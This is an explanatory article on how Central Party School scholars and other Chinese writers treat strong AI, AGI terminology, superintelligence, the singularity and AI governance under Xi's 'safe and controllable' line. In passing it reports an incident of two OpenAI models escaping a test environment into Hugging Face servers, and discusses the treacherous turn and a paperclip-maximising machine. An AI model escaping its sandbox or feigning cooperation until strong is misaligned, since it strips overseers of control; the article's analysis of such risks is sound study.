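# Central Party School scholars on strong AI, loss of control and AI governance

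## The Central Party School and its writing on AI

The Central Party School in Beijing is the Chinese Communist Party's highest school for officials. It trains senior people from the Party, the government and state-owned companies, awards graduate degrees, does research for the leadership, and publishes several journals and a newspaper, *Study Times* (学习时报). Its members also write about AI. They ask whether strong AI (强人工智能) is possible, and whether it could lead to superintelligence (超级智能), which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Strong AI means AI with general human-level intelligence, though many Chinese writers add consciousness or a will of its own. They also ask when such systems might arrive, whether anyone could still direct, correct or stop them, what the state should prepare for, and which rules officials should apply in the meantime. The answers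 matter largely because many of the school's students will have to carry out China's AI rules, and a few may help write them.

### A school for officials

The school was founded in wartime, in 1933 according to Wikipedia's *Central Party School*. Kim Kyung-jin (2026), in *The Chinese Communist Party School*, traces its early history to the Marx Communist School in Ruijin, then the centre of a revolutionary base area, which trained more than 1,000 cadres (the Party's word for its officials) in a little over a year. The school has remained close to the Party's top leaders. Mao Zedong called for a correction of the whole Party's style of study, work and writing at an opening ceremony there in February 1942. Xi Jinping, now general secretary, recalled being the school's president in 2008 in *习近平在全国党校工作会议上的讲话*, a speech to a national conference on Party schools in December 2015.

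Until 2018 there were two such schools in Beijing. The Central Party School trained the Party's leading officials, and the National Academy of Governance (国家行政学院), which answered to the State Council, China's cabinet, trained senior civil servants. In March 2018 the leadership merged them as part of a general reorganisation of Party and state bodies. The merged institution has both names, and its members put both on their papers. For a subject like AI, the merger means that people who study how a ministry should regulate a technology now work in the same institution as people who study Marxist theory.

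The Party's current regulations on its schools, which Zhaotong Ribao (2025), a city newspaper in Yunnan, printed in August 2025, tie the schools closely to the Party's personnel system. The Central Committee sets up the central school, and Party committees in provinces, cities and counties set up their own. Students include leading Party and government officials, civil servants, managers of state enterprises, younger officials marked for promotion, and people who work in propaganda and theory. A committee must consider a candidate's training record when deciding on an appointment or promotion. Each term, serving leaders must teach at least 20% of the class hours in the main courses. Training is the schools' first task, but they are also meant to study Marxist theory, advise Party committees and governments on major practical problems, and run graduate programmes, which is why the central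 school has doctoral students.

The Central Party School also heads a system that, in the mid-2010s, had more than 3,000 local Party schools and nearly 100,000 staff. An argument that gains support in Beijing could readily reach county officials through these schools, but there is no evidence either way on whether any argument about advanced AI has done so.

### Who writes, and where

*Study Times* is the best known of the school's outlets and the easiest to misread, because it prints officials and academics from elsewhere as well as the school's own scholars. On 25 May 2026, for example, its front page carried Zhang Donggang's *Constructing China's Autonomous Knowledge System in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes generative AI as penetrating every sphere of society and setting off deep changes in production. Zhang is the Party secretary of Renmin University, not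 a Central Party School scholar, though the article's placement shows that the paper's editors thought it fit for their front page.

The school's other periodicals include an academic journal, the *Journal of the Central Party School (National Academy of Governance)*; *Administration Reform* (行政管理改革), on public administration; and *Chinese Cadres Tribune* (中国党政干部论坛), for working officials. No article on AI from any of the three has been found. The academic journal may publish mainly professors and the *Tribune* mainly officials, but this is a guess, since no count of their contributors has been found.

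So the word "scholar" is best used strictly, for someone on the school's teaching or research staff. A doctoral student works under the school's supervision and publishes under its name, but holds no post there and speaks with less authority. An outside contributor such as Zhang has only had work accepted by the school's editors.

Eight searches for writing on AI by people at the school found one paper, by the doctoral student Weng Chunlu (2025). *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (roughly, "from two-stage control to four-stage avoidance") proposes a set of safety limits for AI technology. Weng, born in 1998, belongs to the school's teaching and research department for politics and law and works on national security policy and the rule of law. A major project of the National Social Science Fund on modernising China's legal system for national security funded the paper. This account of Weng's views relies on the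 paper's abstract and author note, which establish the main proposals but not the reasoning behind each one.

The searches found no text on AI by a member of the teaching staff, none by a school author in *Study Times*, and nothing at all from the school's own websites. These gaps don't show that its professors have ignored the subject, because the searches were few and stopped early, and an institution of this size with its own newspaper has very probably published much more. But one student's paper is not enough evidence to attribute a view to the school as a whole.

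Weng treats AI as a source of danger that the state should design against. Weng starts from bottom-line thinking (底线思维), a Party planning principle under which officials prepare for the worst case and set limits that nobody may cross. The abstract's central image is an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl. Neither the abstract nor the keywords mention strong AI, superintelligence or the technological singularity (技术奇点), the supposed point after which AI improves itself too fast for people to foresee or steer events. The paper is therefore decent evidence of how someone at the school would govern dangerous AI, but very weak evidence of whether anyone there expects machines to overtake people.

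An article by a scholar of the school carries more official weight than a private opinion, but it is not a statement of policy. All Party schools must "bear the Party's surname" (党校姓党), and Xi told the 2015 conference that a school which failed to do so could not carry out the mission the Party had given it. The school also steers research directly. In a 2020 notice, *关于申报2020年度全国地方党校（行政学院）重点调研课题的通知*, it invited local Party schools to propose research projects within a fixed list of directions and told them not to apply with anything outside it. Experts then reviewed the proposals anonymously, and the school's leaders made the final choice. The notice covers local schools, and the central school's own staff may have more or less freedom. Policy comes in documents from the Central Committee, the State Council and the ministries, which bind officials in a way that a professor's article does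 not. The Party also uses its schools as think tanks, which would be pointless if their members could only repeat decisions already taken. An article is best read as a sign that its author judged the argument acceptable within the Party and that an editor or reviewer let it through. It is not enough to establish whether anyone in power agrees. A doctoral student's paper should be given a little less weight.

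### What the leadership has said

Everyone at the school who writes about AI does so with General Secretary Xi Jinping's statements in mind, and two of his speeches matter most. He gave the first on 25 April 2025, at a collective study session on AI held by the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Party. These sessions take place about every six weeks. An outside expert lectures on a single subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at this one. The Politburo had held only one earlier session on AI, in October 2018.

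Most of what Xi said was about getting ahead in AI. According to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told the members that China must master high-end chips and basic software, use its plentiful data and large industrial base, and support the industry through taxes, government purchasing and education. One of the six paragraphs that report his speech after the lecture deals with danger. In it, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for faster work on laws, policies, standards for use and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies, in order to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The Party had already called for a system of AI safety oversight in 2024, but now the instruction came from Xi in front of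 the whole Politburo.

"Controllable" (可控) has two meanings in the summary. In the passage on chips, Xinhua reports that Xi called for hardware and software that are "autonomously controllable", meaning free of dependence on foreign suppliers. In the passage on risk, the word refers to the behaviour and use of AI itself. The summary does not specify who is to control AI or what would count as losing control. It also does not mention general AI (通用人工智能), a term that can mean either human-level AI or a general-purpose system such as a large language model.

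Work published after the April 2025 Politburo session was not necessarily a response to it. The journal received Weng's manuscript on 9 April, sixteen days before the Politburo met, and the revised version on 29 May. Weng may have adjusted the text in between to suit the new language, but someone at the school was already working on safety limits for AI before the general secretary made his remarks. The similarity between the paper and the remarks suggests shared ideas, including bottom-line thinking, more than obedience.

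Xi's second speech was to a much wider audience. The 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, which ran from 17 to 20 July together with a high-level meeting on global governance, drew official representatives from more than 100 countries and international organisations, according to the Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies, in *环球时报英文版专访龚克教授* (2026). Xi gave the keynote at the opening. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* about who should take the blame if AI gets out of control, lists the speech's four points:

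- openness and shared benefit, with innovation driving development
- a stronger awareness of risk, so that AI stays safe and controllable
- inclusiveness, and mutual learning between civilisations
- solidarity, and better global governance

The second point goes further than anything in the 2025 summary. Xinhuanet's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) quotes Xi as calling for AI to remain "always under human control" and saying that measures to prevent loss of control (失控) must keep pace with the technology. He repeated the Politburo session's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word, but now specified that humans must be in control. The phrase had already appeared in Chinese diplomacy, in the Global AI Governance Initiative that China issued in October 2023. Still, a writer at the school who wants to discuss the loss of human control over AI can now cite the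 general secretary on the need to prevent it.

Zhong's commentary, published in the Party's own press a week after the speech, shows how far that licence reached by the summer of 2026. Zhong begins with an incident that OpenAI had just disclosed, in which two of its models broke out of a restricted test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The commentary then turns to the disagreement among experts over the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with the growing number who call the risk real. Zhong has no apparent connection with the Central Party School, so the commentary can't be treated as the school's view.

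Both speeches reflect a formula that Chinese officials apply to much else besides AI, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全). The word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, as in a machine that does no harm, and security, as in a state that nobody can threaten, so translators have to pick one. In Shanghai, Xi expressed the idea by comparing AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xinhuanet explains that speed and steadiness support each other, and that making AI trustworthy does not mean putting it in shackles.

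The formula gives no guidance on what to do when the two aims conflict. If a safety test would delay a Chinese model by three months while an American competitor went ahead, someone would still have to decide whether the model should wait. This vagueness is presumably useful, because an official who wants more data centres can quote the first half and a lawyer who wants binding limits can quote the second, without either contradicting the general secretary. Zhong uses the formula to criticise both the European Union, for regulation so strict that it holds back innovation, and the United States, for leaving too much to the market. But a writer who accepts the formula cannot comfortably argue that China should stop developing some kind of AI altogether, because that would mean giving up one of the two aims.

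The speeches are less helpful on what AI might become. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should be humanity's "trustworthy tool", and a tool has no will of its own. But Zhong reports that Xi also asked the same audience how people are to live with machines once machines begin to think. The question was rhetorical rather than a forecast, and Xi gave no date and no definition of thinking. The question leaves Chinese scholars room to disagree about whether a thinking machine is possible and what "strong" should mean in "strong AI".

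## What strong AI, general AI and superintelligence mean in these texts

Chinese has three main terms for AI that might equal or surpass people. "Strong AI" is usually about whether a machine has a mind, "general AI" is about how many kinds of task it can do, and "superintelligence" is about how far it outdoes people. Writers use the terms interchangeably, so "general AI" may mean a conscious machine or an ordinary chatbot.

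The definitions below come from engineers, philosophers and military writers elsewhere in China, because no definition by a Central Party School scholar was found. They show the terms anyone at the school would start from, but not which meanings its scholars prefer.

### Strong AI and consciousness

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. In English it has since come to mean, more loosely, AI as capable as a person. Some Chinese writers still use it in a sense close to Searle's.

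In *认知相对论* ("cognitive relativity"), Li Yujian (2024), of Guilin University of Electronic Technology, defines strong AI by whether the machine "具有意识" (has consciousness), not by how powerful its functions are. Many people believe strong AI is near because machines are becoming so capable, which Li calls a misunderstanding. By Li's standard, a machine could outperform every living mathematician and still be weak AI. The definition is clear enough, but an official could do little with it, because there is no agreed test for consciousness and a machine without consciousness can still do a great deal of damage.

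Other writers divide AI into weak, strong and super levels, and tend to leave consciousness out of the definitions. *"弱强超"AI的仿人理路及风控演化研究* (2024), a study of how each level imitates people, describes weak AI as copying part of human intelligence. The next level, "强AI或通用AI" (strong AI or general AI), copies something much more complex and must follow normal human thinking and rules of conduct. Super AI needs all of that plus some means for people to step in and correct its values when conditions are abnormal. Strong AI and general AI are therefore the same thing in this scheme, and a machine can reach that level without any inner life, though Li would presumably not call such a machine strong AI.

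The ladder also suggests that each stage leads to the next. Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University doubts this in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (2025). Yang compares the development of AI to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it, and groups the cracks into technological, philosophical and ontological ones. If Yang is right, better chatbots are not automatically a step towards superintelligence, and anyone who thinks they are needs an argument for each stage.

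In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, published *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025). In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang uses the terms differently again, treating AI's move from weak to strong and its move from specialised to general as two separate developments. This distinction makes good sense, because a system could become more general without becoming strong in Li's sense, and a conscious machine that could only play chess is at least imaginable.

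### The engineers' paper of 2021

Liu Yuqing, Gao Wen and colleagues, a group of engineers outside the school, treated all these ideas as one concept. Their 2021 paper, *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, discusses technical responses to the dangers of strong AI and was part of a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on making new-generation AI secure and autonomously controllable. The Chinese title uses 强人工智能, the English title uses "artificial general intelligence", and the abstract uses "强人工智能(AGI)".

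They define AGI as a set of systems that can handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour, whereas narrow AI needs a separate system for each. Their definition also includes consciousness, values and a view of the world, and they say such a machine might have something like biological instincts. It might share human morals and ways of thinking or develop its own. They reserve "superintelligence" for a later stage, at which AI's cognitive abilities far exceed people's across many fields.

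The paper traces the danger to three sources:

- People cannot explain how the model works, so they cannot confirm that nothing else has influenced its objective.
- Algorithms and hardware fail. The authors' example is a European rocket lost because its software produced numbers with more digits than the hardware could hold.
- Autonomous consciousness may become uncontrollable, as an AGI rewrites the rules of its own development and improves itself beyond human understanding.

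The paper's warnings depend less on consciousness than its wording suggests. The rocket had no consciousness, and a program with no feelings could presumably improve itself if it had the ability. Liu Yuqing and colleagues also borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. That requires goals and foresight, but it isn't obvious that it requires experience. Consciousness matters mainly in their discussion of law, where they ask whether a conscious AGI would be a subject or somebody's property, a question that hardly arises for a machine with no inner life. A reader who thinks machine consciousness is impossible can therefore reject part of their definition and still take most of their warnings seriously.

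The paper's Chinese keywords include 强人工智能 (strong AI) but not 通用人工智能 (general AI), so a keyword search for the second term would miss it, even though its English title is about AGI.

Gao later wrote for a very different readership in *Seizing the Historic Opportunity for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for *People's Daily*. It describes AI as an important engine of economic growth with the typical features of a 通用 ("general") technology. Here 通用 means useful across the economy, much like electricity. Gao has also used "general" to describe a possibly conscious machine.

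### Why 通用人工智能 is ambiguous

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 translates equally well as "artificial general intelligence", which normally means human-level AI, and "general-purpose AI". English speakers usually keep the two apart. The Chinese term is ambiguous because it combines 通用 (*tongyong*), an everyday word for things in general use, with 人工智能, "artificial intelligence".

Yan Hongxiu's 2024 article *论通用人工智能之"通"* examines the character 通 in 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for general AI. If 通 marks a contrast with specialised AI, a general AI has to perform across all domains. If it marks a likeness to human intelligence, designers have to treat intelligence as a whole and take human biology into account. A language model that drafts contracts and writes code partly meets the first requirement but not the second, because it has no biology.

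Specialists do not agree on what general AI means either. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, Liu Yongmou (2024) finds that technical writers share neither a definition nor a measure of it, and calls this a "唯名论困境" (nominalist predicament), in which everyone uses the term without agreeing on what it refers to. Liu adds that promoters oversell general AI while scholars in the humanities use visions of it to criticise technology, and advises policymakers to examine all these claims carefully. *通用人工智能是发展AI的主要方向吗?* (2026) still reports several academic definitions. It expresses doubt that AGI built on language models should be China's main goal, yet recommends developing "data-centre AGI" alongside specialised AI, as if AGI were one of two products to build.

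Two abstracts from 2024 give 通用人工智能 (general AI) very different meanings. *"数字人本主义"视域下的通用人工智能规制鉴衡*, on regulation, treats it as AI that can reach the level of human intelligence and does not yet exist. *通用人工智能产业化何以影响生产关系？*, on political economy, treats it as a technology about to become an industry, with effects on companies and ownership that should be analysed now.

Some writers change what they mean by AGI partway through a text. The editor's note to Rong and Hu's article presents AGI as human-level intelligence, but Rong and Hu later call large language models a representative form of AGI. The article's English translator argues that they meant human-level AGI, because after the first mention they write the English letters "AGI" instead of the Chinese term. Their remark about language models at least partly counts against this reading. Fan Yaolin (2026), who works at a cyberspace security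 research centre under the industry ministry, makes a similar shift in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* ("What Kind of General AI Do We Need"). Fan begins with the AGI that society might or might not want, but many of the dangers Fan describes come from existing software agents: an instruction sent by mistake, an action beyond the agent's permissions, or a call to the wrong interface.

The word 通用 ("general") can also mislead. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, calls AI a "通用目的技术", the economists' "general-purpose technology", and in the same passage denies that it has any consciousness of its own. Yang is describing AI's role in production and does not suggest that any single system is general.

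### One sentence, two readings

The ambiguity matters most in the published summary of a regular meeting on the economy that the Party's Politburo held on 28 April 2023. The Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能, to create an environment for innovation (营造创新生态), and to attach importance to preventing risks (重视防范风险). The summary did not define 通用人工智能.

If the leaders meant human-level AI, then China's most powerful body had publicly told the state to help build machines that match people. The "environment for innovation" would include laboratories studying how minds perceive and reason, as well as companies with products to sell. The risks would have to include losing control of such a machine. A scholar at the school could cite the sentence as high authority for taking that danger seriously, and a foreign government would have some reason to think China had entered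 a race.

If the Politburo meant general-purpose models, it wanted Chinese models of the type behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier and Chinese companies were hurrying to answer. The environment these models needed would be computing power, data and money for start-ups. The risks would be false information, leaked personal data and politically unacceptable output, which China's internet regulator had begun to address that same month in draft rules for generative AI. The scholar could cite the Politburo's sentence in an article on chatbots in government offices, but it would not help in one on superintelligence.

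The setting suggests that the Politburo meant general-purpose models. This was an economic meeting, and the preceding sentence dealt with electric vehicles, charging points and the power grid. The idea was also already familiar in Chinese policy circles. *通用模型的伦理与治理* (Teng Yan, Wang Guoyu and Wang Yingchun, 2022) had discussed the ethics of "general models" (通用模型) in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' bulletin the year before. But the Politburo could have written "large models" or "generative AI", and the term it chose instead had since 2020 been in the name of a Beijing research institute with much larger ambitions.

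In May 2023, Beijing's city government then issued measures on 通用人工智能 that suggest officials may not have felt any need to choose between the term's two meanings. Matthew Johnson (2025) describes them in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*. Most concerned practical needs, such as pooling computing power, building open datasets, and applying models in medicine, finance and self-driving cars. But they also called for "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. The Politburo's drafters may not have drawn a sharp distinction either. General-purpose models are still the better reading of their sentence, since everything in it makes sense without a human-level machine.

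### The dispute among foreign analysts

Johnson, a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, believes that general intelligence has moved from an implicit aim of Chinese policy to an explicit one. He cites the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which lists mathematical models and theory for general AI (通用人工智能) as a research subject. He also cites the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, local schemes in Inner Mongolia, Anhui and Shanghai, and two national measures from 2025. In June the industry ministry told its units to plan "general large models" (通用大模型) together with models for particular industries, and in August the State Council issued its "AI+" plan, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson thinks the Party wants frontier breakthroughs and wide use of AI at the same time, and sees each as supporting the other.

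If so, Johnson is right that a plan to spread AI through factories doesn't prove that Beijing has no interest in AGI. But much of his evidence depends on how one translates 通用. The industry ministry contrasted general models with industry-specific ones, so "general" there only means that a model wasn't built for a particular industry, such as steelmaking or textiles. The Anhui scheme included a national competition in 2023 for *applications* of 通用人工智能, with more than 300 teams. The term probably didn't mean a machine equal to a person there, since no such machine existed to apply. Johnson is also inconsistent about when policy began using the term. He quotes 通用人工智能 from the 2017 plan, then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it.

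The Beijing institute is much better evidence. Its task is to build general agents with core human cognitive abilities, and two national ministries back it. So parts of the Chinese state fund research on human-level AI, but that is far from making AGI the centre of national strategy.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, had already taken the opposite view in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* in June 2025. Rong and Hu's translator, who set out the dispute in 2026, reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh saw little evidence of a top-down Chinese AGI effort and thought the story of a race served Western companies. He also pointed out the double meaning of 通用人工智能. Kyle Chan of RAND, an American research organisation, came to similar conclusions in *Does China Care About AGI?* in February 2026. Chan found that policy documents seldom refer to AGI and noted that Xi did not mention it in his speech to the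 Politburo in April 2025. The translator sides with them against Johnson and adds that the "AI+" plan sets targets of 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which measure how widely people use AI rather than how capable it is.

The critics have the better case on the civilian documents. Their case is weaker on the military, as Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged when he said he could not see into China's defence sector. Rong and Hu work in that sector, at the army's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the army's first large computerised war-gaming system. They treat AGI as a technology that could upset deterrence and that people might fail to control. But they make this argument in a single newspaper article, and its translator found no visible follow-up. Chinese companies are another complication. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named AGI as the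 firm's goal, though that does not make it a state plan.

### A test for any passage

The label is a poor guide to meaning, so readers do better to check whether the passage describes AI that is conscious, has a broad range of abilities, or surpasses people.

| Text | Term | Consciousness | Breadth | Exceeding people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu Yuqing and colleagues | 强人工智能 (AGI) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a later stage |
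| Li | 强人工智能 | Yes | No | No |
| Rong and Hu | AGI | Not required | Yes | Possibly, one day |
| Industry ministry, June 2025 | 通用大模型 | No | Yes | No |
| Politburo, April 2023 | 通用人工智能 | No | Probably | Not stated |

A passage is evidence that its author takes superintelligence seriously only if it describes machines exceeding people. A passage about breadth of ability may concern only a product already on sale. Xi's question to the Shanghai conference, about living with machines once they begin to think, concerns consciousness at most. Zhong reports Elon Musk's warning that AI may escape human control once somebody achieves 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence). That warning is about a machine more powerful than people, although the term itself refers only to breadth. Zhang's large claims for a new era, in *Study Times*, concern software that already exists.

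## Whether and when machines could surpass human intelligence

Nine searches found no text in which a scholar of the Central Party School argues that machines can or cannot surpass human intelligence. They also found nothing by the school's philosophers of science and technology. He Zhe (何哲), probably a member of the National Academy of Governance, may have written in 2016 about the coming AI age, but the searches did not find the articles or their abstracts.

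Two opposing arguments about whether machines could surpass human intelligence are easy to find in Chinese journals, the Party press and business news. One is that intelligence depends on consciousness and social life, which machines lack. The other is that a machine's ability can grow past the human level whatever the machine is made of. None of the writers below is known to work at the school, so their arguments show only what its scholars could have read.

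### Intelligence as a product of social life

A 2024 paper, *基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思* (roughly, "rethinking the theory of an AI singularity in the light of ChatGPT"), makes the sceptical case in Marxist terms. It is probably close to what a philosopher at the Party's own school would write, though that is a guess. According to its abstract, the argument runs as follows:

- Believers in the singularity treat intelligence as computation. They assume that the world is number and that a person is a machine.
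- Both assumptions are abstractions from something richer, so computing power alone cannot show that a machine has surpassed people.
- Believers liken data to experience and algorithms to consciousness. The likeness is purely formal, because it leaves out the social and historical content of human intelligence.
- They therefore mistake a machine's automatic operation (自动性) for autonomy (自主性).

The charge about computation is only half right. Computing power is a bad measure of ability, because even a powerful data centre can't do anything useful without software. But someone can believe in the singularity without thinking that people are machines, as long as they think a machine can get the same results some other way. A pocket calculator divides faster than any accountant, and nobody had to know what the accountant's mind is made of to build the calculator. It makes more sense to compare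 people and machines on actual tasks, and that comparison could go either way.

The point about social content is more interesting. People learn to reason from parents, teachers and colleagues, and by doing work that matters to somebody. A language model doesn't, but it learns from an enormous record of other people's lives. *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha) on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes engineers feeding models the books, scientific papers, conversations and code that humanity has accumulated. Models therefore get social and historical content second-hand, and the real dispute is over how much of it is lost. The argument is stronger for work such as midwifery or village mediation, where much of the knowledge is unwritten, than for tax law, where most of it is probably written down somewhere.

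"Autonomy" can also mean two things. To a philosopher, a machine is autonomous only if it has purposes of its own, and Xi's description of AI as a "trustworthy tool" fits a machine that has none. An engineer would call a machine autonomous if it can work for days without instructions and choose its own methods, even if it has no purposes of its own. A machine needs only the engineer's kind of autonomy to do a job better than the person who now holds it.

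The paper's remarks on unemployment make its position harder to defend. Believers in the singularity fear that machines will put most people out of work. The paper credits them with insight into a serious challenge, that technology may devalue people, and objects only that they overlook how capital steers technology and deprives people of control over it. That may well be a good criticism, but employers don't usually replace workers with machines that can't do the work. Anyone who takes mass replacement seriously has accepted that machines without consciousness or a social life could match many people at many jobs, which is most of what matters to a government when it asks whether machines could surpass human intelligence.

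### Outperforming people without consciousness

*“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'Strong AI' Will Change the World", 2016) is more explicit about the link between consciousness and ability. *People's Tribune*, a magazine under the *People's Daily*, carried it online in the year that the Go-playing program AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol. The article accepts that machines can beat people at particular things, because people build them for that purpose. It adds that weak AI may well pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince a human judge in conversation alone that it is human. But it argues that passing would have no bearing on whether the machine has intentionality (thoughts that are about something) or qualia (the felt quality of experience), and that AlphaGo learns only in a metaphorical sense. It also argues that machines can exceed human ability only "in certain respects"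 until they use quantum mechanics.

It isn't clear how much that last phrase rules out. In 2016 AlphaGo exceeded people in one respect, playing a board game. A later machine might exceed them in ten thousand, including most of those that employers pay for, and each would still count as a certain respect. To show that the list must end somewhere, a sceptic has to name work that nobody can do without having experiences. A sincere promise may need somebody who means it, and comforting the dying may need somebody who knows what loss is, because the inner life is part of the service. But people judge a new drug, a military plan or a piece of software by whether it works, and governments mostly worry about being overtaken in areas like these.

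The condition about quantum mechanics doesn't show that a machine needs consciousness to be highly capable either. Some physicists and philosophers suspect that consciousness depends on quantum effects in the brain. If they are right, an ordinary computer has no experiences, but it could still be very good at chemistry.

By these arguments, a machine without consciousness could outperform people. Li Yujian's definition of strong AI already allows for this because it depends only on consciousness. Zhong takes a similar view of danger on *Qiushi*'s website, retelling Bostrom's story of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole Earth over to making them without any ill will. The danger in the story comes from a capable system that keeps pursuing its goal and has enough tools.

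A sceptic's one remaining good reply is that consciousness might affect what a mind can do. Perhaps people cope with new situations because they are aware of them. If so, a machine without awareness should excel at familiar problems and fail badly at new ones. That prediction would make the philosophical claim testable.

### The case that ability can keep growing

The opposing argument starts from what engineers have already built. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his essay on 6 September 2026 under a title the Chinese report renders as "alien minds" (异类心智). As Guancha reports it, Pachocki says that progress came mainly from a cruder method than many people once thought possible. They had expected that a machine could not reason as deeply as a human until a breakthrough in cognitive science let somebody reproduce the workings of the mind, but engineers mainly added more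 computing power. They set up a network of connections and train it on huge amounts of data, and the abilities develop inside it without anyone writing rules for them. Nobody can explain the result line by line, the way they can explain ordinary software.

If Pachocki is right, machines don't need to copy the human mind to be capable, so there is one less reason to expect them to stop at or below the human level. But they may not keep improving, because a method that has worked for ten years can stop working, especially when nobody fully understands why it worked.

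Yang Yanqing makes a fuller case in *从通用人工智能到超级人工智能还有多远* (2026), an article for the business news outlet Yicai on how far general AI is from superintelligence. Yang sets an unusually high standard: a superintelligence must outdo an organisation of tens of thousands of top experts in almost every field. Yang gives physical reasons for thinking this possible. Electronic circuits are not limited by the speed at which neurons fire. A program can take in text on the scale of the whole internet in a very short time and recall it exactly. Anyone who holds a model's trained weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can copy them instantly to produce millions of workers with the same full experience. The copies could also share their internal states directly, without first compressing them into words.

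These advantages hold whether or not the machine is conscious, which makes this a better argument than one based on how clever today's chatbots are. But they are advantages of speed, memory and number. Yang Yanqing treats general AI as the median human level across most cognitive tasks and imagines running millions of such systems together. That would obviously amount to superintelligence for checking a million contracts, but on a problem that needs an idea nobody has had, a million average minds might be no better than a thousand. Yang accepts that the crucial question of how a group's intelligence grows with its size and the complexity of its members' interactions is still open.

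There is also a theoretical ceiling, AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every environment a computer program could describe and gives simpler ones more weight, so that a program of *n* bits counts in proportion to 2^−*n*. It then picks the actions with the highest expected total reward. No real machine can do this, because the calculation would never finish. Yang Yanqing describes today's large models, which combine training on vast amounts of data with a search for good answers, as a limited approach towards that ceiling. The comparison shows that the theory of ideal agents sets no limit at the human level, but it does not show how near the ceiling a machine could get or what resources it would need. The physical limits Yang Yanqing lists are all unrelated to the human brain: the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase a piece of information, and the maximum information that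 a given space and energy can hold.

Yang Yanqing describes four routes to higher levels of AI, which could operate together: larger scale, new network designs, self-improvement, and coordination among many systems. According to the article, researchers widely believe that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, will not be enough. Yang Qingfeng's doubts about a smooth path from one level of AI to the next would apply to these routes too, since each needs its own evidence.

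### The technological singularity

The singularity depends on machines improving themselves. The idea reached a mass Chinese readership largely in translation. In January 2015 Tim Urban, an American blogger with a degree in politics, published a long article on the road to superintelligence. A Chinese version appeared in February and spread widely on the messaging app WeChat, billed as the strongest argument for the singularity. Wang Weilian, then at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, complained about this in June in *奇点理论* (2015), whose full title is a question about whether singularity theory is science or junk science. Wang objected that the article's hand-drawn charts had no sources and no real data behind them.

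Urban drew on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the idea that more advanced societies advance faster than less advanced ones, so progress speeds up further progress. Kurzweil estimates that the twenty-first century will bring a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. Wang's complaint about data also applies to this figure, because there is no agreed unit for measuring progress.

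*奇点降临* (2016) ("the singularity arrives"), an article published in *Science & Technology Review* (科技导报) after AlphaGo's victory, defines the singularity more precisely, as the moment when a computer can design a better computer or a program can produce a more powerful program. From then on, hardware and software would evolve by themselves at explosive speed, and human intervention would no longer play the leading part. According to the article, most people take the singularity to mean the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, and think it very far off. The article's definition is better because it describes an event that somebody could check for and depends on what the machine does, not on whether it has a mind. The article also questions the comfortable belief that AI is harmless because it has no self.

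The article then makes the serious mistake of claiming that deep learning was already close to this point or past it. Its evidence is that a neural network changes its own connections and weights as it learns. Those changes make a program better at its task, which is quite different from a program designing a better program. AlphaGo, for example, became a stronger Go player, but no amount of Go would have taught it to build its successor. The article itself notes that the basic learning mechanism had improved very little.

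Ten years later Yang Yanqing describes what closing the loop would involve. AI would design new networks, training methods and even chips. It would generate training data by playing against itself, then train on the best results. Specialised systems would divide the research among themselves, as members of a laboratory do. Once progress depended mainly on the supply of computing power rather than on how fast human engineers work, each improvement would speed up the next.

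Whether self-improving AI produces an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that the first doubling of AI's ability takes twelve months, and that each doubling also doubles the speed of research. If every doubling needs the same amount of work, the next ones take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. Infinitely many doublings then fit into two years, which is a singularity in the strict sense. If each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, every one takes twelve months, and growth is fast but steady. If each needs four times as much, they take twelve months, then twenty-four, then forty-eight, and progress keeps slowing. The self-improving machine is the same in all three cases, so the difficulty of the remaining research matters just as much as whether such a machine is possible, which is often what people argue about when they discuss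 the singularity.

Yang Yanqing expects a gradual change, citing research which suggests that innovation needs ever more effort for the same result. Several other things could slow it:

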